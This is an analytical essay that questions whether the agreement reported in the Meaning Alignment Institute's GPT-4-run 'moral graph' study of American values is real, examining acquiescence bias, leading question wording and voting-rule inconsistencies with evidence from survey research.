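# Survey and wording artifacts in studies that find agreement about human values

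## The moral graph study and the agreement it reported

Some researchers think that people disagree about morality less deeply than they seem to. On this view, people who quarrel about abortion or raising children will agree once an interviewer gets past their slogans and asks which values are wiser. The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 experiment in which a language model interviewed 500 Americans, wrote down their values and composed short stories about people who move from one value to another. The participants judged the stories, and their judgments went into a "moral graph", a network in which an arrow between two values means that participants agreed one was wiser than the other in a given context.

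The Meaning Alignment Institute ran the experiment with a grant from OpenAI. It published the first account, *OpenAI x DFT*, in October 2023. DFT stands for Democratic Fine-Tuning, the institute's plan to train a chatbot on values that the public supplies. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) gave a fuller account five months later.

The result matters for coherent extrapolated volition, a well-known proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under this proposal, an advanced AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that those wishes converge. If they don't converge, the proposal gives little guidance. Klingefjord and colleagues call it perhaps the most popular framing of what AI should optimise. They offer the moral graph as an approach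 that is easier to inspect, because it is built by asking people what they care about and recording their answers, rather than leaving a machine to infer their values from their behaviour.

It matters whether the agreement is real or an artifact. An artifact is a result that comes from how a study measures something and would appear even if that thing were absent, as when a bathroom scale reads two kilograms with nobody on it. Real agreement persists when researchers change the wording, the direction of the question, the author of the text and the sample. Most survey results probably contain some of each, and it is hard to say how much.

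### How the study worked

The researchers recruited their 500 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. According to *OpenAI x DFT Early Results*, an early copy of the results, each participant chose one of three questions to weigh in on, all of which a user might type to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework when he spends all his time at the computer. In the third, someone asks which weapons the January 6th rioters used.

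Participants had to say what ChatGPT should consider when it answers, rather than answer the question themselves. In its 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute argues that people will always disagree about exactly how a model should respond, but can agree much more on what it should take into account. Two participants on opposite sides of the abortion debate may both want the girl to think her decision through, and so agree about how to advise her without changing their views on abortion.

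OpenAI's GPT-4 interviewed each participant by chat. It usually began by asking what they pay attention to when they make a choice based on the value in question. If a participant replied with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule protects. It could also ask for a story from their own life, or ask whom they admire and what that person would pay attention to. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants completed a text, including some who had opened with "Abortion is murder".

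That text is the values card, a short list of what a participant attends to when making a kind of choice. The format follows from the three researchers' unusual definition of a value as a set of criteria that a person uses in choosing and that matter to her beyond their usefulness for the choice. In their example of picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend, whether the place allows the intimacy the friendship needs is a value, while whether it is open is only a practical criterion. Under this definition, a single word such as "honesty" can cover several values. One person who is being honest watches for doubts about her evidence, while another watches for a bodily sense that she means what she says, so the two get different cards.

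Each card also has a title and a one-line summary, which participants saw. In a talk on *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, the speaker told the audience to ignore both because a model generates them and they are "not super important". Participants could ask for changes until the card satisfied them, but if a prompted model had classified a new card as equivalent to an existing one, they saw the existing card instead.

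Participants next saw six cards, some from their own scenario and some from the other two, and selected those that would be wise to apply. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take the match as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations. The rates would also match if the cards were so broad that people could not tell which question they had come from. Both rates were low, so at least on this screen, participants were not approving whatever they saw.

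The arrows came from the last task. GPT-4 grouped cards that might be more or less wise versions of each other and wrote transition stories, in which a fictional person moves from one card's value to another's, such as from discipline to curiosity. Each participant read three stories and answered yes, no or not sure to whether the person had become wiser. The researchers drew an arrow where a majority of those who judged a transition said yes. The graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows. Half the participants completed the whole process in 15 minutes or less.

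PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages, then turned the arrows into a ranking. A card scores well if arrows lead to it from cards that themselves score well. If one participant judges A wiser than B and another judges D wiser than A, the first vote also helps D. The researchers like this because it lets rare expertise rise in the ranking. Their example is "Informed Autonomy", the card that came up most often in 60 conversations with participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. As the votes came in, the card rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in the ranking by direct votes. The drawback of the method is that a few votes near the top of a chain, including any mistaken ones, can decide which value wins.

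Five hundred people with three stories each can cast at most 1,500 votes. Spread evenly over 100 arrows, that is 15 votes per arrow, and fewer if some votes went to transitions that never became arrows. If 10 of 15 people say yes, the graph includes the arrow, but the 95% confidence interval for support among similar people runs from about 42% to 85%. A single arrow is therefore weak evidence about Americans, and the case for convergence has to rest on the pattern across the whole graph.

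### What "wiser" meant, and why the researchers expected agreement

Klingefjord and colleagues say that a person considers one value wiser than another, in a given context, if she no longer needs to choose by the old value once she has learned to choose by the new one. The new value might clarify what was really important about the old one, an idea they take from Charles Taylor, or balance the old one against other important values, an idea they take from Ruth Chang. A parent who comes to think that family harmony matters more than curiosity has only shifted her focus to something else, which the definition does not count as a gain in wisdom.

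Participants, however, judged a story and answered a question that used the ordinary word "wiser." The researchers wrote the stories to suggest the kind of gain they had in mind, but concede in a footnote that this does not guarantee participants understood "wiser" in the same way.

The Meaning Alignment Institute had three reasons to expect agreement. The main one is that many conflicts over values are conflicts between slogans. Someone may support "Defund the Police," for example, out of a concern that doesn't clash with anything an opponent cares about. The 2023 report criticizes the World Values Survey on the same grounds. Respondents to this large international poll say whether, for instance, we depend too much on science and not enough on faith. They split on that statement, but they aren't asked what faith or science makes possible in their lives. The institute suspects that their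 reasons would overlap far more than their answers do.

Two people may also seem to disagree because they are thinking of different contexts. One value may suit a person in distress and another a person making a decision. Finally, some conflicts have a balancing value that both sides can accept as wiser than their own, such as knowing when tact should yield to honesty.

When none of this works, the process leaves the pair out of the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues say this happened about 4% of the time.

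These hypotheses are sensible, but the researchers also built them into the procedure. They set out the design two months before the results, in the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*. There they write that "white supremacy" is not a value by their definition, and that an interviewer should look beneath it for a relatable motive, such as "protecting my community", that the participant can endorse on reflection. They add that the model's wording of the cards makes it easier for people of different ideologies to embrace the same card. They use the word "wise" partly to steer participants away from choosing what serves their own interests or their group's.

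If the definition excludes whatever divides people, their agreement on what is left is not very surprising. The agreement can still be real, and the researchers may have found concerns that people share but rarely voice. They also say that their process suits questions with a win-win answer and should not decide contests over power. But the finding covers only the concerns that remain after an interviewer has set aside people's political goals, group interests and rules, which makes it a much smaller claim than "Americans agree about values".

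### Four kinds of agreement

The published accounts report several kinds of agreement, and summaries tend to run them together. They answer different questions.

| What the study reports | What participants were judging | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of one's own card | Whether the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they care about | 89.1% felt well represented |
| Direction of the arrows | Whether a person in a story became wiser | 2 of 71 candidate arrows dropped as contested |
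| Acceptance of the final graph | Whether their own card ended up in a fair position | 89% agreed |
| Agreement across parties | Nothing separate: the institute searched the story votes | "Many instances", with no count in the report |

The 89.1% approval rate is a good sign that the cards are sound raw material, but it does not show that participants agree with one another, since 500 people could each approve a card of their own that contradicts the next person's. Participants answered the follow-up survey on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a 4 or a 5 as agreement. They also found no correlation between how ideological a participant's opening message was and how well represented the participant later felt, which they took as a sign that the interview does not alienate committed partisans. That may be right, but when nearly everyone gives a high rating, there is little variation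 for ideology to explain.

The survey is also the only part of the study with comparison groups. The researchers ran two deliberations with 300 participants each on Pol.is, a platform where people submit short statements and vote on those of others. One repeated an earlier project that had used Pol.is to collect public rules for a chatbot, and the other used the abortion question. The moral graph process scored higher on every relevant question. The Pol.is groups had no interview, cards or stories, so the comparison shows that people preferred the moral graph process as a whole, but not which part they were responding to or whether any part inflated their agreement.

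The claim about convergence rests on the arrows, because there people with different starting points judged the same transition. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, only 2 of the 71 candidates with enough votes were excluded because participants disagreed about which value was wiser. On its face, that is a striking result for topics like abortion, but two features of the design temper it. First, the software chose each participant's three stories by how close they were in theme to her own card, so the people who judged an arrow were a selected group with related concerns. A participant whose card was far away in theme was unlikely to vote on it. One can argue that those nearby are the right judges, because they know the value from the inside, but the selection still limits who was asked. Second, an arrow counted as contested only if a substantial minority thought it should point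 the opposite way. Participants who dissented because they thought the two values were unrelated were not counted.

The 89% figure for acceptance of the final graph is also a problem, because the 2024 paper describes it in two ways. In the section on legitimacy, Klingefjord and colleagues say they showed participants their own card and two neighbours from the graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. They then asked whether the participant's card had ended up in a fair position, and 89% said it had. In an appendix on ideology, they say they asked participants with a "less wise" card whether they endorsed the winning card ahead of their own, and that 89% did. The appendix refers back to the section on legitimacy, so both descriptions seem to be of the same result.

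The two descriptions differ substantially. Someone who says her card has a fair place has accepted a procedure, or perhaps just a picture of three cards that looks reasonable, while someone who ranks the winner above her own card has changed her mind, or at least says she has. I can think an election fair and still wish my candidate had won. The groups differ too, since the question about fair position goes to every participant and the question about ranking goes only to those whose card lost. The paper also relies on the stronger reading in its discussion of superintelligence. The researchers argue there that people could check the moral reasoning of a system wiser than themselves, and one of their two grounds is that participants endorsed, after the fact, the values that others had judged wiser than theirs. That ground is much weaker if the question was about fair position. The account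 of fair position is the safer guide to what the 89% means, because it is the one that describes what participants saw on the screen.

The participants' ratings of the process had no practical consequences. The Meaning Alignment Institute points out that participants had not used a model trained on the graph when they gave them, and it expects satisfaction to fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

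People quote the study for its finding of agreement across parties. The 2023 report says in its summary that Republicans and Democrats come to agree on the values a chatbot should use, and its text describes many instances in which members of each party vote for separate values and then come together on a third. According to a footnote, the institute looked for cases in which a Republican voted for value A, a Democrat voted for value B, and both voted for value C, the Republican as wiser than A and the Democrat as wiser than B.

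That is a search for pairs of people, which are easy to find. Five Republicans who said yes to the story from A to C and five Democrats who said yes to the story from B to C make 25 pairs. If most participants say yes to most stories, such pairs will turn up regardless of what the parties think. The two members of a pair need not even have judged the same story, since the Republican approved a move away from A and the Democrat approved a move away from B. It would be more informative to compare the share of each party that said yes to each arrow with the share that said yes to stories in general. The report breaks down its satisfaction questions by party, but not the responses to the arrows.

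### Two descriptions of the voting rule

The two accounts also differ on how votes determined which arrows were kept. Klingefjord and colleagues describe three possible answers (yes, no, not sure) and a simple majority rule. In the 2023 report, participants could call the change an increase in wisdom, a decrease, or an unrelated or parallel concern, or say they were unsure. Most voters had to favour an arrow, and the institute discarded it if a substantial minority thought it ran the other way or if the answers had high entropy, meaning that they were too spread out over the four options.

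The difference affects how much agreement an arrow represents. Under a bare majority rule, a vote of 51 to 49 makes an arrow. The 2023 rules would reject that vote if the 49 all wanted the arrow reversed, but might well accept it if the 49 thought the two values unrelated. Entropy measures how spread out the votes are. It is calculated as −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each option's share of the votes. It is zero when everybody gives the same answer and two bits when four options draw equal shares. If 80% call a transition wiser and the rest divide 10, 5 and 5 over the other options, the entropy is 1.02 bits. If 55% call it wiser and 45% call the values unrelated, the entropy is slightly lower, at 0.99 bits, so an entropy filter that accepts the first vote also accepts the second.

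Neither text states the cut-off for entropy or for a substantial minority. The 2023 report refers readers to the institute's code for the details and to an export of the data. The totals also differ between the two texts. In the 2023 report, 71 candidates less 2 leaves 69 arrows, while the paper has 100. Two in 71 is just under 3%, while the paper says that about 4% of conflicts went unresolved. The researchers may have relaxed a threshold or counted differently between the two publications, but neither text explains the change.

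### What the researchers concede, and what has followed

The method's weakest point, which Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge, is that it is open to bias from GPT-4. The model wrote the stories and was told to make each transition look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They say more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway participants in either direction, and they suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' own chats.

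The Meaning Alignment Institute hopes that a very capable AI might one day extend the graph and have people check the new arrows. In 2023 it wrote that this would work only if the AI were unable to produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary transitions. The same condition applies to the trial of 500 people. If GPT-4 could have written an equally persuasive story for the opposite move, a participant's yes to the original story is weak evidence about the values in it. Neither account reports testing whether GPT-4 could do this.

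Soon after publication, a reader raised the general point in a comment on the announcement, *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, on the forum LessWrong. The reader's biggest question was whether the researchers had data on how sensible changes to the process would affect their results.

In the 2023 report, the institute proposed a larger graph with 100 cases instead of 3 and participants from around the world, at a cost of $50,000 for recruitment and computing. According to the 2024 paper, the team was already training a model on a new, larger moral graph. That graph seems to have had no human participants. In Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications*, an undated list of projects, the large-scale graph then in progress is labelled "synthetic", which in this field usually means that language models generate the data. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal on the funding site Manifund,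 Klingefjord likewise planned to generate data according to the institute's theory of moral learning, train a model on it, have crowd workers assess the model and write a paper. He mentions no results in his closing note on the grant.

In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a version of Meta's open Llama 3.1 model that the institute trained on synthetic conversations to mark the values behind its answers. No paper accompanies it. The model may be useful, but its training data cannot show whether Americans agree about values.

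Since then the institute has moved on to institutions and markets. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems and the organisations around them need richer models of value than preference rankings or loose text, and cites the attention-based definition of values as an example. It lists among the problems with its own approach that the work is "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. The Meaning Alignment Institute newsletter has covered AI market intermediaries, the character of models and a call for testers of a social app. None of its post titles up to February 2026 announces a larger graph from human participants, a rerun of the 2023 study or a version with controls.

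## Acquiescence, the tendency to say yes

Some people tend to answer yes, true or agree whatever a statement says, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Each arrow in the moral graph needed a majority of participants to say yes when asked whether the person in a story had become wiser. If enough of them would have said yes to any story, some arrows reflect this habit rather than a judgment about values. How many depends on how strong the habit is and whether it affects judgments about values as much as answers to factual questions, where researchers have mostly measured it.

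### What acquiescence is, and why people do it

Unlike acquiescence, social desirability (the wish to give answers that make one look good) depends on what the statement says. A person who wants to look good says yes to "I always keep my promises" and no to "I sometimes cheat", while an acquiescent person says yes to both. The two tendencies can also have opposite effects on answers to the same question. Someone who believes an embarrassing conspiracy theory may deny it to a pollster, while someone who has never heard of it may agree that it is true.

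Careless answering differs from acquiescence. People who click at random on a yes-or-no question say yes about half the time, which pulls the result towards 50% and makes a large majority look smaller. Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert, in *Reversed Item Bias*, use "carelessness" more narrowly, for people who work out what a questionnaire is about and then answer from that general impression, without noticing that one of the statements runs the other way. On their account, this mistake happens while a person is reading, whereas acquiescence happens when she picks an option, so grouping similar statements together should make carelessness worse but leave acquiescence unchanged. To measure acquiescence separately, they average each person's answers over many unrelated statements, since someone who agrees with nearly all of them probably doesn't hold all of those opinions.

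Confirmation bias can look just like acquiescence in survey results. If an interviewer asks whether you are talkative, you tend to remember times when you talked a lot, and if she asks whether you are quiet, you tend to remember times when you kept quiet. You answer sincerely both times, but from a one-sided set of memories. A researcher can't distinguish this bias from acquiescence by asking one group about talkativeness and another about quietness. She has to ask the same people both questions. Those who say yes to both are acquiescing or careless, while those who answer consistently but lean towards whichever trait they were asked about first show confirmation bias.

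*Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) reviews three explanations for why people acquiesce and finds some support for each.

The simplest explanation for acquiescence is personality. Some people are polite, dislike friction and go along with what others say. In *Who's a yea-sayer*, Posten (2022) found that people who generally trust others agreed more with a wide range of statements. In a real choice, they were also more likely to keep the default option the researcher had suggested.

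Another explanation is deference. Respondents may assume that a statement on a questionnaire reflects the researcher's beliefs, and agree with it because they think the researcher knows better. This overlaps with demand effects, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and act on that guess.

Finally, people may agree because it takes less effort. When they test a claim, they tend to look for reasons it might be true before reasons it might be false. Someone who has no ready answer and doesn't want to work one out may say yes without looking for reasons against the claim.

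The explanation that people say yes as a shortcut should most worry anyone who studies values this way. Few people have considered whether a fictional parent grows wiser by moving from discipline to curiosity, so few will have an answer ready.

### Fifty-three questions asked two ways

The most thorough recent measurement comes from Hill and Roberts's *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023), which reports on six online surveys in the United States and China. About 8,000 people took the surveys between 2016 and 2021. There were 53 questions, counting a few that appeared in more than one survey. Most concerned rumours, conspiracy theories or political facts, and many came from well-known earlier studies.

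Hill and Roberts wrote a second version of each question with the opposite meaning. One person might judge "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", while another judged the same sentence with "DID NOT" in capitals. Each person saw one version of each question, chosen at random. Hill and Roberts counted a person as endorsing the original claim if she answered "true" to the original version or "false" to the negated one, and counted "don't know" as not endorsing it. If nobody acquiesced, the two versions would give the same percentage of endorsements, apart from sampling error.

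For 52 of the 53 questions, endorsement was higher with the original version. The exception was a question about whether US officials planned the attacks of September 11, and Hill and Roberts suspect that they phrased its negation badly. The negated version stated that officials tried to prevent the attacks and did not want a war in the Middle East. Someone who thinks the officials were merely negligent would reject that statement and so be counted as believing in the plot.

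The size of the gap varied widely. The wording made little difference to how many people endorsed the claim that the Chinese government created the coronavirus as a weapon. But 64% endorsed the true claim that the FBI director told Congress in October 2016 about newly found emails relevant to the Hillary Clinton investigation when they saw the original version, and only 22% did when they saw the negated version. Two questions concerned democratic norms. In the first, 80% agreed that "Presidential candidates should accept the outcome of elections even if they narrowly lose", but only 52% disagreed with the statement that candidates need not accept it. In the second, 24% agreed that regular people sometimes need to be a little violent to make sure votes are counted correctly, while 12% disagreed with the statement that they do not need to be.

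Acquiescence persisted even when people could earn money for accuracy. In some of the surveys, participants gave the probability that a statement was true, on a scale from 0 to 100, and could earn small bonuses for accurate answers. In their online appendix, Hill and Roberts report gaps on questions of this type of 9 to 27 points in China and 6 to 46 points in the United States. Testing whether payment reduces acquiescence would require a paid and an unpaid group answering the same questions.

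The average effect also depends on who answers. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) re-examined the questions about news from the 2016 election. They found an average gap of 14.7 points in the original data, 11.7 points in a repeat on the same survey platform, and 4.9 points on a panel with more reliable respondents.

These results fit the shortcut explanation fairly well. The gaps were larger in China, where many questions were about American conspiracy theories that respondents had probably never heard of. Cruz and colleagues also asked about a claim that most Americans had heard, that a city manager in Springfield, Ohio, had confirmed credible reports of pets being eaten. On the better panel, reversing that statement made no significant difference. However, wording effects on that panel were strongest when "not sure" was offered as an answer,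 even though that option lets people without an opinion say so.

However, strong conservatives and strong liberals acquiesced more than people with weaker views, although they should have less need to guess. Hill told IGCC, a University of California research institute, that he and Roberts do not fully understand why.

Education doesn't help decide between the explanations either. Like older studies, Hill and Roberts first reported more acquiescence among less educated people. They reversed this finding in a 2025 correction because a survey company had given 14 people an education score of −3105. Cruz and colleagues then found no link with education on the better panel.

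### Two ways to correct for yes-saying

If a researcher has both versions of a question, she can try to work out what people would have said without acquiescence. Hill and Roberts do this with a simple model. Let Y* be the true level of belief in the claim and d the push towards yes. The push raises endorsement when yes means belief and lowers it when yes means disbelief:

Y(p) = Y* + d for the original version

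Y(n) = Y* − d for the negated version

Adding the two equations removes d, so Y* is the average of the two percentages. Subtracting them gives 2d, so d is half the gap between the percentages. For the question about the FBI director, belief is (64 + 22) / 2 = 43%, and d is 21 points.

Hill and Roberts write that acquiescence sometimes causes overestimates of 40 and 50 percentage points, but those figures match the largest gaps between the two versions. In their model, the original version overstates belief by only half the gap, so the overestimate for the FBI question is 21 points, which is still large.

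The model assumes that the push is equally strong in both directions. Hill and Roberts say they have not tested this, and they advise researchers to report the results from the two versions separately as well as the corrected figure.

A rival model starts from people rather than from a push. Suppose that a share *a* of respondents says yes to everything, and that everyone else answers sincerely. Let *b* be the share of the sincere people who believe the claim. Then:

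Y(p) = a + (1 − a)b

Y(n) = (1 − a)b

Now the whole gap is *a*, the share of people who always agree. For the FBI question, that share is 64 − 22 = 42%. The remaining 58% include the 22% who rejected the negated version, so 22/58, or 38%, of them believe the original statement.

Both models start from the same two numbers, but one gives 43% and the other 38% because they treat people who always agree differently. When Hill and Roberts average the original and negated versions, such a person counts as a believer if she gets the original and as a disbeliever if she gets the negated one. They in effect assume that half of the yes-sayers believe the claim, which adds 21 points to the 22 from sincere believers. The rival model gives belief only among people who answer sincerely, so it describes the whole population only if the yes-sayers would divide in the same way as everyone else. The answers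 don't show whether they would. The true figure for the population could be anywhere from 22%, if none of the yes-sayers believes the claim, to 64%, if they all do.

The choice of model matters more when opinion is lopsided, because averaging pulls the estimate towards 50%. Suppose 2% of sincere respondents believe an outlandish claim, and 20% of all respondents say yes to everything. Measured belief would be about 22% with the original wording and about 2% with the negated wording, so the average would be about 12%, six times the rate among sincere respondents.

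Here are both corrections for four of the questions that Hill and Roberts asked.

| Claim | Original version | Negated version | Average of the two | Always agree | Belief among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The FBI director told Congress about new emails | 64% | 22% | 43% | 42% | 38% |
| The new emails changed his view on charging Clinton | 44% | 11% | 27.5% | 33% | 16% |
| Candidates should accept a narrow loss | 80% | 52% | 66% | 28% | 72% |
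| People sometimes need to be a little violent to get votes counted | 24% | 12% | 18% | 12% | 14% |

The claim about accepting a narrow loss still has majority support under either correction. A finding of shared values can therefore be inflated and still be mostly right. Yes-saying adds little when nearly everyone sincerely agrees. If a fifth of respondents agree with everything and 90% of the rest sincerely accept a claim, the survey shows 92% agreement. But a researcher who sees only the 92% can't tell this case from one in which half of the respondents agree with everything and 84% of the rest accept the claim.

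### How yes-saying can make two parties seem to agree

Suppose researchers ask members of two parties whether one value is wiser than another. In the first party, 70% think so, and in the second, 30% do. If half of each party says yes to every question and the other half answers sincerely, the survey will record 85% agreement in the first party (50% plus 70% of the other half) and 65% in the second (50% plus 30% of the other half). It will show a solid majority in both parties, even though most of the second party doesn't hold the view.

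Reversing the question would expose the problem. If the researchers asked the same people whether the second value was wiser than the first, 65% of the first party and 85% of the second would also agree, so majorities of both parties would have endorsed two opposite claims.

Assuming that half of respondents are yes-sayers is extreme, and that share is higher than even the FBI question implies. A smaller share can still turn a minority into a majority. If sincere support is 30%, about 29% of respondents would have to be yes-sayers. If the share of yes-sayers is close to the 14.7-point gap in the original election data, yes-saying can produce a majority only when sincere support is at least 41%. If it is close to the 4.9 points of the better panel, sincere support has to be at least 47%, so yes-saying would change the majority only when opinion is nearly tied.

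Yes-saying also narrows the gap between the parties. If the same share of each party always agrees, the gap is multiplied by the share that doesn't. In the example, where half of each party always agrees, it falls from 40 points to 20.

But the shares may not be the same. Hill and Roberts found that people acquiesced more when a statement suited their own ideology. For the most widely reported fake news stories, endorsement of the original versions was 15 points higher among people whose politics they suited than among others. With the negated versions, the difference was only about 8 points. In that case acquiescence made the two sides look further apart than they were.

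The same arithmetic shows how this happens. If sincere support stays at 70% and 30%, but half of the first party and only a tenth of the second say yes to everything, the results are 85% and 37%, and the gap grows from 40 points to 48. A critic of the moral graph therefore can't assume that yes-saying produced its agreement across parties, because that would have happened only if the stories appealed to both sides about equally. They may have, since the software gave participants stories close in theme to their own cards. If people say yes more readily to stories they like, most participants saw some of that kind.

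### What can go wrong with reversed statements

Reversing a question is the standard test for acquiescence, but the test has faults of its own.

Some respondents probably missed the "not", even though Hill and Roberts used capital letters to prevent this. Anyone who misses it is counted as holding the opposite view, because a believer then answers true and a disbeliever answers false. If most people believe the claim, these mistakes lower endorsement in the negated version, which looks like acquiescence. The mistakes raise endorsement and hide acquiescence if most people reject the claim.

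Only a great many such mistakes could explain the largest gaps. About two-thirds of respondents would have had to miss the "not" for misreading alone to lower endorsement of the FBI claim from 64% to 22%. That share would be higher if some of those who rejected the original version had said false rather than "not sure". The negated version also said that the director kept the matter to himself, which is hard to misread.

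A more serious difficulty is that the two versions may not be exact opposites. The phrase "kept to himself" adds a detail that the original lacks. Saying that candidates "need not" accept a loss is also weaker than saying that they should refuse to, and someone could think that candidates should accept a loss as a matter of good character but aren't obliged to. In their appendix, Hill and Roberts repeat the analysis with only the 35 questions whose negations they consider unambiguous. All 35 show the gap, and the average bias is slightly larger than for the other 18, so inexact negations don't explain the general pattern. But the 18 questions they left out include the one about violence and two of the most striking, the 64/22 and 80/52 questions. The 44/11 question about charging Clinton is a better example of a large gap, because its negation only adds a "not".

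Exact opposites are even harder to find for values. Saris and colleagues point out that a person can disagree with "I am generally a happy person" because she is unhappy, because she is neither happy nor unhappy, or because she is always happy and "generally" is too weak. Similarly, someone who denies that honesty is wiser than tact may think they are equally wise, or that it depends on who is listening. If researchers count her answer as favoring tact over honesty, they record a disagreement that doesn't exist.

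Some questions also show little sign of acquiescence, including the claim about the coronavirus and, on the better panel, the one about pets in Springfield. So a researcher has to reverse her own questions, because she can't correct her results by subtracting the average gap from a different set.

### Questions that offer no "yes"

Researchers can also avoid the problem by asking questions that don't call for agreement. An interviewer can ask whether your health is excellent, very good, good, fair or bad, instead of asking whether you agree that it is excellent. Saris and colleagues call this an item-specific question, because the answer options fit the thing it asks about. It also takes one less step to answer. Someone asked "How often are you happy?" only has to work out how often she is happy, but someone who reads "I am usually happy" must then translate that into a degree of agreement.

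Saris and colleagues tested both formats in the European Social Survey, which interviews probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of being invited. Respondents answered the same question twice in different formats, about an hour apart. The researchers used these answers to estimate each format's quality, meaning the share of the variation in answers that reflects people's opinions rather than random error or the format itself.

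In one experiment across 14 countries, researchers asked people how doctors behave. Item-specific questions about whether doctors discuss treatments with patients and treat them as equals scored about 0.75. Agree/disagree versions scored about 0.4 with the word "usually" and about 0.2 with "rarely". A third question, about whether doctors keep the whole truth from their patients, did badly in every format, perhaps because patients don't know. Item-specific questions about immigration also did better than agree/disagree ones.

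These scores don't isolate acquiescence, because any habit people have in answering an agree/disagree scale lowers the quality of the answers. In another experiment, about people's jobs, the item-specific questions did better mainly because the answers contained less random error, and yes-saying is not random error. The results are a good reason to prefer item-specific questions, but they don't show how many people say yes to everything.

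The format has spread to major surveys. According to Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, the American National Election Study adopted it as a remedy for acquiescence. The study's 2020 questions on misinformation used a related approach. Respondents saw a claim and its negation side by side, chose the one they thought more likely to be true, and then rated their confidence. Hill and Roberts think this is better than the usual true-or-false question, but the order of the confidence options still changed some results. Among people who chose the statement that most scientific evidence shows childhood vaccines cause autism, 10% were extremely confident when that option came last and 15% when it came first.

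Multiple choice has its own problem, since the researcher has to decide which alternatives to offer. Hill and Roberts tested it with the rumour that President Obama's health reform created "death panels" to decide who deserved care. About a fifth of the people who had endorsed the rumour as a true-or-false item later chose a different false option, that the reform had nationalised health care. Hill and Roberts found no evidence that multiple choice was the better method.

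The risk of acquiescence in the moral graph vote depends on which of its two published descriptions is right. The 2024 paper gives the answer options as yes, no and not sure, which leave plenty of room for acquiescence, while the four options in the 2023 report come close to an item-specific question. If the 2023 description is right, simple yes-saying is a weaker objection to the study than it first appears, although participants could still defer to a story written to make the change look wise.

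### From facts to values

Almost all of this evidence concerns facts, and values may be different. People who don't know what the FBI director told Congress have to guess, but they don't have to guess whether they care about honesty. On familiar moral questions, people may have firm answers and little need to fall back on saying yes.

Knowing the right answer to a factual question can keep people from simply saying yes, but respondents often have no way to check an answer to a moral question. General statements about values are also easy to accept, because most of us can think of some situation in which patience is wise and another in which boldness is.

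There is a little direct evidence that yes-saying can create a false finding about something close to values. *The American Voter* (1960) examined a psychological scale that measured authoritarian attitudes by asking people to agree with statements. As Hill and Roberts recount, earlier researchers had found that less educated people were more authoritarian, and *The American Voter* showed that this was due only to their greater tendency to agree. The false finding in this case was a difference between groups rather than agreement between them.

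In the 2023 study, the two questions about democratic norms are the closest to questions about values. Hill and Roberts meant them as questions about how democracies operate, but concede that one can reasonably read them as questions of opinion. The gaps were 28 and 12 points. Respondents could hardly have been unaware of the subject, since the survey ran in December 2020, when the presidential election was still in dispute. Hill suspects that the timing widened the gaps. The results can't establish how much people acquiesce about values in general, because there were only two questions, their negations were imperfect, and the survey ran in an unusual month.

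This question matters because the agree/disagree format is common in moral psychology. Half of the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire, one of the field's standard tests, consists of 15 such statements. In 2023, Hill and Roberts called for new work on acquiescence in measures of policy views, and the 2026 replication by Cruz and colleagues again used claims about political events.

A reasonable guess for now is that yes-saying adds between a few and about 25 percentage points to agreement with an unfamiliar moral statement, with the lower figures more likely among attentive respondents. After a correction of that size, a value that 80% of people endorse would usually keep its majority, but an arrow in the moral graph that passed with 55% might lose it.

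## Asking whether someone "became wiser"

People tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. The moral graph vote may have added a separate bias towards yes, because participants had just read a story in which the change of values turned out well. That makes "Did this person become wiser?" a leading question, meaning one whose wording or accompanying material favours one answer. The story may sway even participants who don't say yes out of habit, and more answer options would not prevent that.

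### What makes the question leading

The participants read a case for only one side, so anyone who thought the opposite move would be wiser had to come up with that idea unprompted. With a neutral question, they would compare two values and say which, if either, is wiser in a given situation.

"Wiser" is also a word of praise. Klingefjord and colleagues chose it because they think it gives most people the right intuitions about how to compare values, and it may well do so. But a person who has thought about her life and changed her mind seems wiser than one who never thought about it, whatever she concluded. Participants can therefore say yes because they approve of the reflection, without having a view on the value it led to.

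GPT-4 wrote the story in steps. Klingefjord and colleagues print one example in full, a move from a card called "Inspiring Discipline" to one called "Igniting Curiosity" in the context "When motivation is an issue". GPT-4 was first asked what both values were really about, and it answered that it was a sense of achievement and personal growth. When asked next what had been clarified about the first value, it said that curiosity can drive growth and achievement more powerfully than discipline alone. It then explained how this discovery had changed three of the four items on the discipline card, and finally wrote the story. GPT-4 was never asked whether anything had been clarified at all, or whether discipline offers something that curiosity lacks.

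### The discipline story, and the same story backwards

The narrator of the finished story used to believe that discipline was the key to success, but sticking to routines and following role models often left them exhausted and uninspired. Then a casual conversation with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research, with "no need for discipline or force". The narrator realised that curiosity can be a more enjoyable and sustainable way to grow and achieve.

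In this story, the narrator gets only fatigue from discipline and only delight from curiosity, and never reaches the dull part of astronomy. The narrator's eyes light up, which is the sign that the curiosity card tells ChatGPT to look for. The word "realize" also implies that what the narrator realizes is true. To answer no, a participant has to contradict the narrator about the narrator's own life.

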